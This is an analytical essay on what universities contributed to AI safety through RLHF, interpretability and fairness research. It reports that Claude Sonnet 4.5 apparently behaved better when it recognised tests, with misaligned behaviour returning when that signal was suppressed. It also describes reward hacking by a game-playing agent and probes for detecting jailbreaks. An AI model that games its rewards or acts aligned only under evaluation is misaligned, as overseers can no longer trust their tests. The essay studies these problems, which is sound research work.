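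Developers still use RLHF for qualities that a program can't easily check, such as tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a process in which developers keep updating the comparisons and the reward model. They can also have a language model make the comparisons, which is cheaper but may pass on that model's biases. DPO has spread beyond language to image generation. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviewed ten technical reports published between April 2025 and April 2026 on leading image generators, and found that developers had settled on combining DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from DeepSeek.

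This makes it harder to say what the credit is for. Few developers still follow the InstructGPT recipe exactly, but Lambert argues that newer methods build extensively on the ideas and infrastructure of RLHF. If he is right, researchers in Texas, Paris and Oregon deserve some of the credit for today's reasoning models, though each step between their work and these models makes their share harder to estimate.

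### Is RLHF safety research?

People in the safety community disagree about whether RLHF counts as safety work, because it also made models far more useful. The researchers' motives are fairly clear. Christiano and colleagues wanted to communicate complex goals to machines. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, along with books and articles by Bostrom and Russell, on what could happen if the goals were wrong. A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed reward models as a research direction for alignment in general. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. All of this is safety research under a definition based on aims, such as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's.

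InstructGPT also improved on some measures of safety. On one test, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks that required using only the information provided, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

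Sceptics can reply that RLHF mainly produced a better product. OpenAI's main measure was how often people preferred the model's answers, and almost half of the customer prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a short story. Lambert credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible, and that success drew far more attention and investment to language models. If research counts as safety work only when it does more for safety than for capabilities, RLHF might not qualify.

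It is also unclear how well RLHF would work on much more capable systems. It teaches a model to produce what people approve of, which is safe only if they can tell when something is wrong. Even in simple games, a system could exploit a faulty reward model. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Collecting feedback throughout training helped, but that depends on people noticing the problem.

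A defender of RLHF could say that its usefulness is an advantage, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that customers like. OpenAI found that the training made its model worse at some standard language tests, an effect it called an "alignment tax", but removed most of this loss by mixing in some of the original training. RLHF's usefulness does seem a good reason to expect companies to adopt it, but it also suggests that they had a strong commercial reason to develop something similar anyway. If so, the safety researchers deserve less credit for its benefits and less blame for its harms.

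### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, applied to a doctorate and a fellowship in the previous section, can also divide the credit for RLHF between universities and companies. Each party's share is what it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join.

Suppose the university's idea alone is worth 1, the company's work alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 10. If the university joins first, it adds 1 and the company adds 9. If the company joins first, it adds nothing and the university adds 10. Averaged over both orders, the university adds 5.5 and the company adds 4.5. The idea came first, so using only the actual order would give the university 1 and the company 9.

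Now suppose that the company would have reached 8 without the university, perhaps by inventing a similar method. The university adds 1 if it joins first and only 2 if it joins second, so its share falls to 1.5 and the company's rises to 8.5. Nobody did anything differently, so the credit has changed only because of a guess about what the company would have done by itself.

| Assumption | Universities | Companies |
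|---|---|---|
| University alone 1, company alone 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Company alone would have reached 8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| University alone would have reached 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Either of two universities could supply the idea | 4 (2 each) | 6 |
| Either of two companies could do the work | 7 | 3 (1.5 each) |

Each of the last three rows differs from the first in one way. The numbers are invented, but the last two rows show a real problem, which is that a party others could replace gets a smaller share even if it did excellent work. Researchers in Texas, Paris and Oregon had overlapping ideas, so losing any one group might have mattered little. OpenAI and DeepMind could perhaps have replaced each other as well.

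Some historical evidence suggests that universities could have managed without the companies. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. A university could easily have paid that, though it excludes salaries and failed attempts. Academics were also working on similar problems. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), whose authors were mostly at universities, introduced a rival method called COACH five months before Christiano's paper.

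Three months after Christiano's paper, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) added deep learning to TAMER and trained a system to play Atari bowling with 15 minutes of human feedback. The system often played better than the people who trained it, and it needed only an ordinary laptop. The researchers came from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia and the University of Texas at Austin. They knew of Christiano's paper and compared their method with it, so their work was not completely independent, and they tested only one game. But they were extending a method that one of them had helped invent in 2009, and they would probably have done so without OpenAI or DeepMind.

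The university-alone figure may be well above 1 for the 2017 work on games, but it is probably much lower for InstructGPT, which needed a very large language model. Lambert estimates that preference data alone could cost between $100,000 and $1 million, more than most groups outside the big companies could afford.

It is harder to know what the companies would have done without the universities. Drafts, emails and dated code from OpenAI and DeepMind would be better evidence than citations, since researchers may cite earlier work that they found only after designing their own method. The second row of the table would be closer to the truth if these records showed that the team had built a working system before reading Akrour's or Wilson's papers, and the first row would be closer if the team had started from those papers after its own attempts failed. Project records from Texas could also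 show whether work on Deep TAMER began before Christiano's paper appeared.

For DPO, the roles were reversed. Stanford simplified a method that the companies already had working, and it would have had little to simplify without them. The companies would have gotten most of the value without Stanford. DPO mainly made training on preferences cheaper and easier, which mattered most to groups that couldn't afford full RLHF.

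The result also depends on how much we count as part of the university's idea. A capable company team could probably have reinvented training a reward model on comparisons, since several groups had come up with versions of it. But if the idea includes reinforcement learning and the statistics of preferences, it is hard to see how the company could have reached 8 alone.

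## What has academic work on interpretability contributed?

Interpretability research studies how a model produces its behavior, which RLHF changes but does not explain. It is the largest topic among the conference papers on safety, and university researchers worked on it long before most safety specialists did. Their record is hard to judge because academics promoted several of the best-known methods for explaining a model and also helped show that they were unreliable.

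### How the methods work

A saliency map explains a single prediction. If a model labels a photo as a bird, the map highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest method calculates, for each pixel, how much the score for "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly. For a model whose score is 3 times its first input plus 0.5 times its second, the map gives 3 to the first input and 0.5 to the second. Karen Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford introduced this approach for image models. LIME, which came from the University of Washington in 2016, instead alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the results. If a model calls a film review negative, LIME might show that the word "dull" mattered most.

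University researchers in natural language processing did much of the early work on probes, which test whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, contain a particular piece of information. For example, researchers might record the activations for a thousand sentences and train a simple classifier to tell from them whether each sentence has a singular or plural subject. If the classifier works on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that this kind of research flourished between 2016 and 2019.

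Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what information it uses. In activation patching, they might run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then copy some of the activations from the second run into the first. If the model now answers "Rome", those activations carry information that affects its answer. Two groups first applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). One was at Stanford, and the other combined researchers from Salesforce, Harvard and Israeli universities.

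Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how the parts of a model work together to produce a behaviour. For example, a language model given the sequence A B A B A can predict that B comes next. In 2022, a team at Anthropic traced this ability to pairs of attention heads, the components that control which earlier text the model uses. Some heads locate an earlier A, and others pick out what came after it. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI, in a series of posts beginning in 2020, and researchers from that project later continued the work at Anthropic.

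### Testing the explanations

A saliency map can look convincing and still reveal nothing about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained model's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they compared maps from models trained on correct labels with maps from models trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a shoe might be labeled "shirt". A map that depends on what the model has learned should change a lot in both tests.

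Plain gradient maps and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every layer was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. The result for Integrated Gradients, a method from Google, was less clear. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the label.

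The tests also have a weakness. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that if a picture contains only a handwritten digit, the maps for a trained model and a random one might both reasonably highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ, for example by putting an espresso next to a baboon and training a model to name only the espresso. Guided BackProp passed on these tasks, but this doesn't show that it is a good method, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the checks may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

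Another way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps people predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this at the University of North Carolina with 32 undergraduates, who gave more than 2,100 responses. In one version, the students studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and predicted its decisions on new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other version, they saw one decision with its explanation and predicted what the model would do if someone edited the input. The model got half of the cases wrong, so students couldn't succeed by simply giving the right answer.

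Only two of the five methods clearly helped, and only in some conditions. LIME raised students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, from a baseline of 71 percent, when the model was predicting people's incomes from census-style records. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy by about 10 points on edited inputs. No method clearly helped with film reviews. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

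These results are less precise than they look. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons at a 5 percent significance threshold, so chance alone would produce about one significant result. Some combinations of method and data had only a few students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The experiment is still good evidence against large benefits, and it shows that asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor test.

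Later work was closer to the concerns of safety researchers, who often want to find flaws that nobody suspects. Researchers had used LIME to show that one model recognised wolves by the snow behind them, which suggested that explanations could reveal such flaws. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray or a blurred background. They compared these models' explanations with those from normal models, and asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use.

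None of the explanations helped people detect the problem unless they already knew about the irrelevant signal. Even then, only one method helped, and only if the signal was visible. The saliency methods could also flag models that had no such flaw. These tools may still help an auditor who knows what to look for, but hidden goals or deception in an advanced model would presumably be harder to guess in advance than a hospital tag.

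Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result covers methods that are both "complete", meaning that the importance scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and a baseline input, and "linear", meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

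For example, suppose a lender's model uses only income, and gives a score of 0 to someone with no income and 10 to an applicant earning $50,000. A complete method has to give the applicant's income an importance of 10, whatever scores the model gives to incomes in between. The applicant can't tell from that number whether earning another $1,000 would raise or lower the score, but running the model again with $51,000 would show this. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then querying the model repeatedly.

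The tests have lasted better than some of the methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, used the 2018 randomisation check on a new kind of image model. Researchers have also replaced the students in prediction tests with language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states in its full title that "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations". If a language model can predict the answer without using the explanation, a correct prediction isn't evidence that the explanation was useful.

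### Credit for the faults and for finding them

A sceptic of academia can use these results to argue that much of the academic work on explanations had little value for safety, since the methods often failed to do what safety researchers would want from them. A defender can reply that academics discovered these failures, and that safety researchers might otherwise have trusted the explanations.

Both views overstate the role of universities. Guided BackProp came from the University of Freiburg, but Integrated Gradients came from Google. Adebayo was at MIT but did the 2018 work during a residency at Google, and most of his co-authors worked there. Been Kim of Google co-wrote that paper, as well as the 2022 study of irrelevant signals and the impossibility proof. Of the critical papers described here, only Hase and Bansal's came entirely from a university.

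The field also deserves less than full credit for correcting its own mistakes, because its unreliable methods made the corrections necessary. But the criticism had effects beyond saliency maps. Olah has said that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency methods, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that scepticism about those methods was growing at the time. If the criticism helped push him and others towards studying a model's internal parts, it contributed to a research programme that safety specialists later adopted. Olah was already interested in studying those parts, though, and his interest probably had more effect than the scepticism.

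### Three ideas that moved between universities and companies

**Causal abstraction** is a theory of when a simple causal account faithfully summarizes a more complicated system. Sander Beckers and the Cornell computer scientist Joseph Halpern published an influential version in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford applied it to neural networks. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it starts by adding the first two. We run it on 4, 5 and 6 and save the activations that we think hold the sum of the first two numbers. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If we are right, 9 replaces 3 and the answer changes from 6 to 12. Repeating this with many inputs tests our account of the network.

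The theory gives mechanistic interpretability a clear standard, but the field has only partly adopted it. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that current mechanistic research rarely refers to causality. Some academics would reserve the term "mechanistic" for explanations of the complete causal path from input to output. Most of the field's early work, including Anthropic's discovery about attention heads, would not qualify because it describes only part of that path.

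Research on **editing facts** in language models came mainly from universities. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern and the Technion introduced ROME. They used activation patching to find layers that mattered when a model recalled a fact, then changed the weights in one of those layers so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The work reached the safety community quickly. Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, discussed it in a popular guide the same year. Barez and colleagues include knowledge editing among the safety applications of interpretability.

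**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) are an attempt to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, and each feature ideally has a single meaning. If x stands for the activations, d₁, d₂ and so on for the features' directions, and f₁, f₂ and so on for how strongly each feature is present, then:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

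In a standard version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + …, where none of the strengths can be negative. The penalty tends to make the SAE use few features. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 3. The SAE could use 3 units of a feature for the first neuron and 3 units of a feature for the second, a total of 6, or it could use about 4.24 units of a single feature that points equally along both. Both options reproduce the activations exactly, but the single feature has the lower penalty, so training favours it.

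Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the basic idea of sparse coding in 1996 in research on vision, and other academics, including Andrew Ng at Stanford, developed it further. NLP researchers were using related methods by 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that promising results from Anthropic in 2023 inspired a flurry of work on sparse autoencoders. A group that included Lee Sharkey of the nonprofit Apollo Research published similar results around the same time. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

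As with RLHF, universities supplied much of the mathematics, while companies and nonprofits showed that it could work on large language models. Later papers are even harder to classify as academic or non-academic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo, Harvard and MIT, among others.

### Do these methods make models safer?

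Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then tested whether they helped with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with ordinary linear probes at detecting when a user wanted help with something harmful, using Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safeguards. To see whether the detectors would work in unfamiliar conditions, the team tested them on another 3,850 prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks.

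The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

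This was one task, and SAEs were useful in another way. They revealed that harmful and harmless prompts in the original data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, and doing so may have made the probes look better. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and DeepMind, found that simpler methods could also detect problems of this kind. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the work, reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler methods even in difficult conditions.

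University researchers had been developing the winning method, linear probes, for about ten years. That counts in academia's favour, although linear probes are so simple that DeepMind's researchers could surely have invented them. The harder academic lesson was how to test such methods. NLP researchers had learned that a probe sometimes seemed to extract more information from random data than from a trained model, and had argued for years about suitable baselines. DeepMind's team later concluded that it would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had tested SAEs on practical tasks instead of measuring how accurately they reproduced activations. It might have reached that conclusion sooner if it had paid attention to the debates about probes earlier.

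Working with a model's internals has still produced some practical successes. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't improve on it.

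DeepMind's team used this case to explain why it had given up, at least for now, on completely reverse-engineering models and would concentrate on measurable safety tasks. Nanda made the same argument in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team still considers SAEs good for discovering things that researchers didn't know to look for, such as a hidden goal. Saliency maps did this badly in the 2022 study, so SAEs may have some value that a comparison with probes doesn't measure.

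Barez and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, are similarly cautious about whether understanding how models work makes the models safer. They think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss. They also propose common standards for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms. They warn that a partial or mistaken explanation could give developers false confidence, which is a reasonable worry after the experience with saliency maps.

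### Did safety researchers rediscover academic work?

Many NLP researchers think that safety specialists ignored what universities had already published. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that studied language models with little contact. Academics had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. Until mid-2023, the mechanistic community mostly shared its results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only events, and some members opposed publication because it might speed up capabilities. Popular guides for newcomers often began their history of the research in 2021 or 2022.

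Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that whether a paper is called "mechanistic" often depends more on who wrote it than on what they did. Their clearest example is activation patching. Nanda's guide attributed the technique to the 2022 ROME paper, two years after other researchers had first used it on neural networks. The guide also classed activation patching as mechanistic but ROME, which depends on it, as non-mechanistic.

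Most of their other evidence comes from social media. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion complained that one paper had not engaged with about five years of relevant work, and Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". These remarks show that several experts were annoyed, but not how often researchers rediscovered earlier work or how much time that wasted. Transformer's report of the complaint relies on the same paper, so it adds little independent support.

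The complaint also doesn't fit a division of researchers by employer. The paper that annoyed Belinkov lists Andy Zou, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, among its authors. Academics can overlook each other's work, especially if they belong to different communities.

*Alignment Gaps*, a forum post by an employee of the telecoms company Ericsson, more broadly accuses specialists of overlooking academic work. The author chose four topics from a 2024 alignment course, including mechanistic interpretability, and looked for academic papers that specialists had missed. For interpretability, the main gap was formal verification, which can prove, for example, that every input in some range leads to an acceptable output. The author argued that interpretability researchers should try such methods on their own concepts, and reported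 being told that good tools could take only seconds to check some properties of networks with hundreds of millions of parameters.

The post gives useful leads, but it is weak evidence of rediscovery. Its author called it an "informed guess", admitted a bias towards formal methods and did not count how many papers had missed relevant work. A commenter compared some of the criticism to asking why a paper on human psychology didn't cite research on mice. The author replied that researchers should at least search for similar work and explain why it does or doesn't apply. That seems fair, but a paper can fail to cite a neighbouring field without repeating its results. Measuring rediscovery would require checking whether the main results in a sample of safety papers had already appeared elsewhere.

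Defenders of the mechanistic community reply that it opened a direction universities had neglected. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports their view that detailed accounts of a model's mechanisms give deeper insight than earlier NLP methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree. They call the approach "crucial and novel within computer vision", where most interpretability research was about saliency maps, and say Anthropic's work on pairs of attention heads went beyond earlier studies of single heads. But they think the approach continued what academics were already doing in language research.

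Even computer vision had some early interpretability work. Barez and colleagues point out that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University had shown by 2014 that early layers of an image model detect edges and later layers detect more complex patterns. In the 1990s, other researchers had extracted simple step-by-step rules from small language-processing networks. OpenAI and Anthropic turned such scattered efforts into a sustained programme, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the specialists with bringing in money and many enthusiastic newcomers.

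It is less clear whether all this attention was good for safety. Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and on funders associated with them. DeepMind's disappointment with SAEs gives his view some support. If he is right, universities' slowness to take up mechanistic interpretability did less harm than the specialists think, although some of the methods that now seem most useful came out of the same surge.

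## Can research on fairness make advanced AI safer?

Fairness research is the study of whether AI systems treat people and groups justly, for example when they help to decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. It is less obvious how this work might help with a very capable model than how interpretability research might, but Leech counted parts of it among the academic work that could help with AGI. Universities seem to do most fairness research, so how much credit they deserve for safety in the narrow sense depends partly on whether he was right.

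According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics and AI safety both emerged as fields from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI systems. Ethics grew faster at first. In 2020, the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted 318 papers on ethics and 34 on safety. From 2020 to 2025, they accepted 1,778 papers mainly about fairness and discrimination, compared with 2,182 on all safety topics combined. Few fairness researchers had AGI in mind, so most of this work can help make AGI safer only if its results or methods also apply to AGI.

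### When fairness criteria conflict

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black people as higher-risk, but only 23 percent of white people. The program's developer replied that a high-risk rating was about as likely to be correct for Black defendants as for white defendants. Both claims were broadly true, and Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University explained why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017).

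Suppose a program predicts which people in two groups will reoffend. In each group, 80 percent of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 20 percent of those who reoffend. Half of group A reoffends, but only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
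| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway. An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to suffer this as an innocent member of group B. Chouldechova's formula gives the same result:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the program misses. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, only the base rate can differ, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates.

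The developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 5 percent, but would have to give up something else. If the program still caught 80 percent of reoffenders in group A, 94 percent of its flags there would be correct, so a flag would mean something different in each group. If 80 percent of its flags there were still correct, it would miss 80 percent of group A's reoffenders.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan of Cornell and Sendhil Mullainathan of Harvard proved a similar result for numerical risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions for a fair score. A score of 30 percent should mean a 30 percent risk in every group, reoffenders should have the same average score in every group, and so should non-reoffenders. No scoring system can meet all three conditions unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions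 are perfect.

### What this means for an AI system's goals

Safety researchers already knew that goals are hard to specify. The fairness results add a case where specification fails because people want incompatible things. Each requirement sounds reasonable and is precise, but a developer who specifies all of them has asked for something impossible. Someone has to choose which to relax, and how a society should choose among conflicting values is a separate problem.

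A more capable system would reduce the conflict but not remove it. If 99 percent of flags were correct and the program missed only 1 percent of reoffenders, the false positive rates would be 1 percent for group A and 0.25 percent for group B. Group A's rate would still be four times as high, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than one. So the conflict matters most where outcomes are hard to predict, which probably includes many of the decisions people would want to hand to an advanced system.

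The proofs concern error rates in groups with different base rates. They don't show that human values are inconsistent in general, or that aligning AI with them is impossible. They also don't show whether a trained system will adopt the goal its developers chose. A developer could settle every trade-off sensibly and still end up with a system that pursues a different goal.

### Measuring the right thing

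The health care algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied is closer to the problems that worry safety researchers. It was meant to find patients who needed extra care, but it predicted how much each patient would cost. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Obermeyer's team calculated that fixing this would raise the percentage of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5. The algorithm predicted costs well, and the mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need. Reward hacking starts from the same kind of gap between a measurable target and what people care about.

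In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research argued that many disputes about fairness are really about such gaps. They recommended using tests from the social sciences to check that a measure captures what it is meant to, such as whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing and predicts what it should.

Safety research could benefit from the same discipline. Silva and Oduro found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics and about 1 percent studied people. Among ethics papers, 69 percent also used automated metrics, but the share that studied people was ten times as large. Roytburg and Miller note that safety researchers often use benchmarks in place of judgements about values, a habit that critics call "safetywashing". If a benchmark for honesty mostly measures general knowledge, a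 model could score higher without becoming more honest.

Fairness researchers also ask whose interests a system serves, and this has led them to find faults in safety methods. Silva and Oduro cite papers showing that toxicity filters, methods for making language models less toxic, and alignment training can all harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. For instance, a filter might treat ordinary phrases in that dialect as offensive. The researchers presented these findings as ethics, but the findings are equally about how well the safety methods work. RLHF could cause similar harm if the people comparing answers also misjudge the dialect.

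Bristow and colleagues raise the related difficulty that disadvantaged people may learn to expect less than would be good for them. A system could then be aligned with their stated preferences and still serve them badly. This problem affects any method that learns goals from people's choices, and it would remain even if the system followed its training perfectly.

### From model cards to system cards

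Testers of frontier models have clearly adopted one practice from fairness research. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research audited three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. Good average accuracy had hidden the fact that the programs were wrong about up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

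The following year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, proposed a remedy in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. It describes what the model is for, how the developer tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people. OpenAI published a card for GPT-2 later in 2019 and credited Mitchell's paper as its inspiration.

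OpenAI acknowledged the same influence in its 2023 system card for GPT-4. A system card covers the model and the rest of the product, including safeguards such as filters. The GPT-4 card discussed social bias, but it also reported tests by the Alignment Research Center of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI was using a format that fairness researchers had designed to expose unequal error rates to report evidence about loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic now routinely publish system cards when they release major models.

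Universities deserve only some of the credit for this. The model cards paper had nine authors. Eight worked at Google and the ninth, Deborah Raji, listed a University of Toronto address, so it counts as company research by the definition used here. But the paper appeared at a conference that academics had helped to build, now called FAccT, and it drew on audits like Buolamwini's.

It is also hard to say how much the cards have improved safety. Developers write their own, and a card can be no better than the tests behind it. Companies would probably have documented dangerous capabilities in some form without the example of fairness research, since governments and customers were asking about them. They took from that research a ready-made format and the expectation that a release should come with a list of the model's faults.

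The companies have been less willing to act on the original concern, discrimination. Silva and Oduro report that most developers' frameworks for severe risks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are two exceptions. Under Nvidia's framework, an independent ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

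Audits remain much more common in ethics than in safety, at least in conference papers. Silva and Oduro counted 178 ethics papers mainly about auditing, and 13 safety papers on auditing or evaluation by outsiders. The count leaves out most testing by companies and government institutes, which rarely becomes a conference paper, so the real imbalance is probably smaller.

### Andrew Critch's ratings

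Andrew Critch made the most explicit attempt to weight research areas like those on Leech's list. He was a research scientist at CHAI when it announced his survey with David Krueger (2020). In a follow-up post later that year, Critch gave ten existing areas a score out of 10 for how much they help with "existential safety", meaning the prevention of risks comparable to human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was then and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. Seven of the ten areas are below.

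| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he gave essentially no weight to other researchers' views. He scored fairness well above agent foundations, the theory of ideal agents that MIRI is known for, and above preference learning, which includes RLHF.

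He hoped that fairness research would make computer scientists think about society as a whole and feel more responsible for what they build. It might also make them more sensitive to unfair uses of power. He thought it was unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say, and that concern about fairness could slow the release of systems that would concentrate power in a few hands.

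Critch's other reason was political. Governments find it hard to demand something that nobody knows how to do, because companies can plausibly call the demand unrealistic. That is harder once researchers have published a solution. Critch thought that fairness and interpretability research made AI easier to govern in general by showing that AI companies could meet some demands.

Critch gave interpretability its higher score partly because it reduces the chance that developers misjudge their own systems. He also thought it could make agreements between rival companies and countries possible by helping them check one another's AI. He gave robustness to unfamiliar data a score of only 1 because he expected companies to use progress there mainly to release more products sooner. Unlike Leech's formula, his scores account for the harm that others might do with the results.

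The reasons to think fairness research makes advanced AI safer depend on how it changes researchers, companies and governments, more than on any particular theorem or algorithm. Such effects are difficult to check. Critch gave Twitter's policy on civic integrity as an example of a company meeting a public demand, but he attributed the policy to pressure from employees and the public, not to research.

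Critch's ratings also depend on his view of the danger. He wrote the post largely because he feared that aligning one AI system with one person would not be enough to keep a world of many people and many systems safe. Someone who expects the main threat to be a single misaligned system would have good reason to rank fairness lower and agent foundations higher.

The forecasts weaken the case for putting more people into ordinary fairness research. Critch expected the area to keep growing, and he used "neglect" to mean a lack of technical progress, not of attention. He thought accountability would remain much more neglected. He warned that most fairness work had not been done with existential safety in mind, and he considered research that did connect the two "quite neglected". He advised people who care about existential safety to learn from the field and redirect it, so his score of 6 does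 not mean he endorsed everything that Leech might count.

### Systems that evade oversight

A program like COMPAS doesn't behave differently when someone is testing it, so auditors can usually assume that their results will hold in ordinary use unless the data changes. They can't assume this of a system that recognises tests and behaves better during them. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour reappeared once researchers suppressed activations associated with being tested, which suggests that the difference already matters. Comparing the model's answers across groups more carefully would not have revealed this problem.

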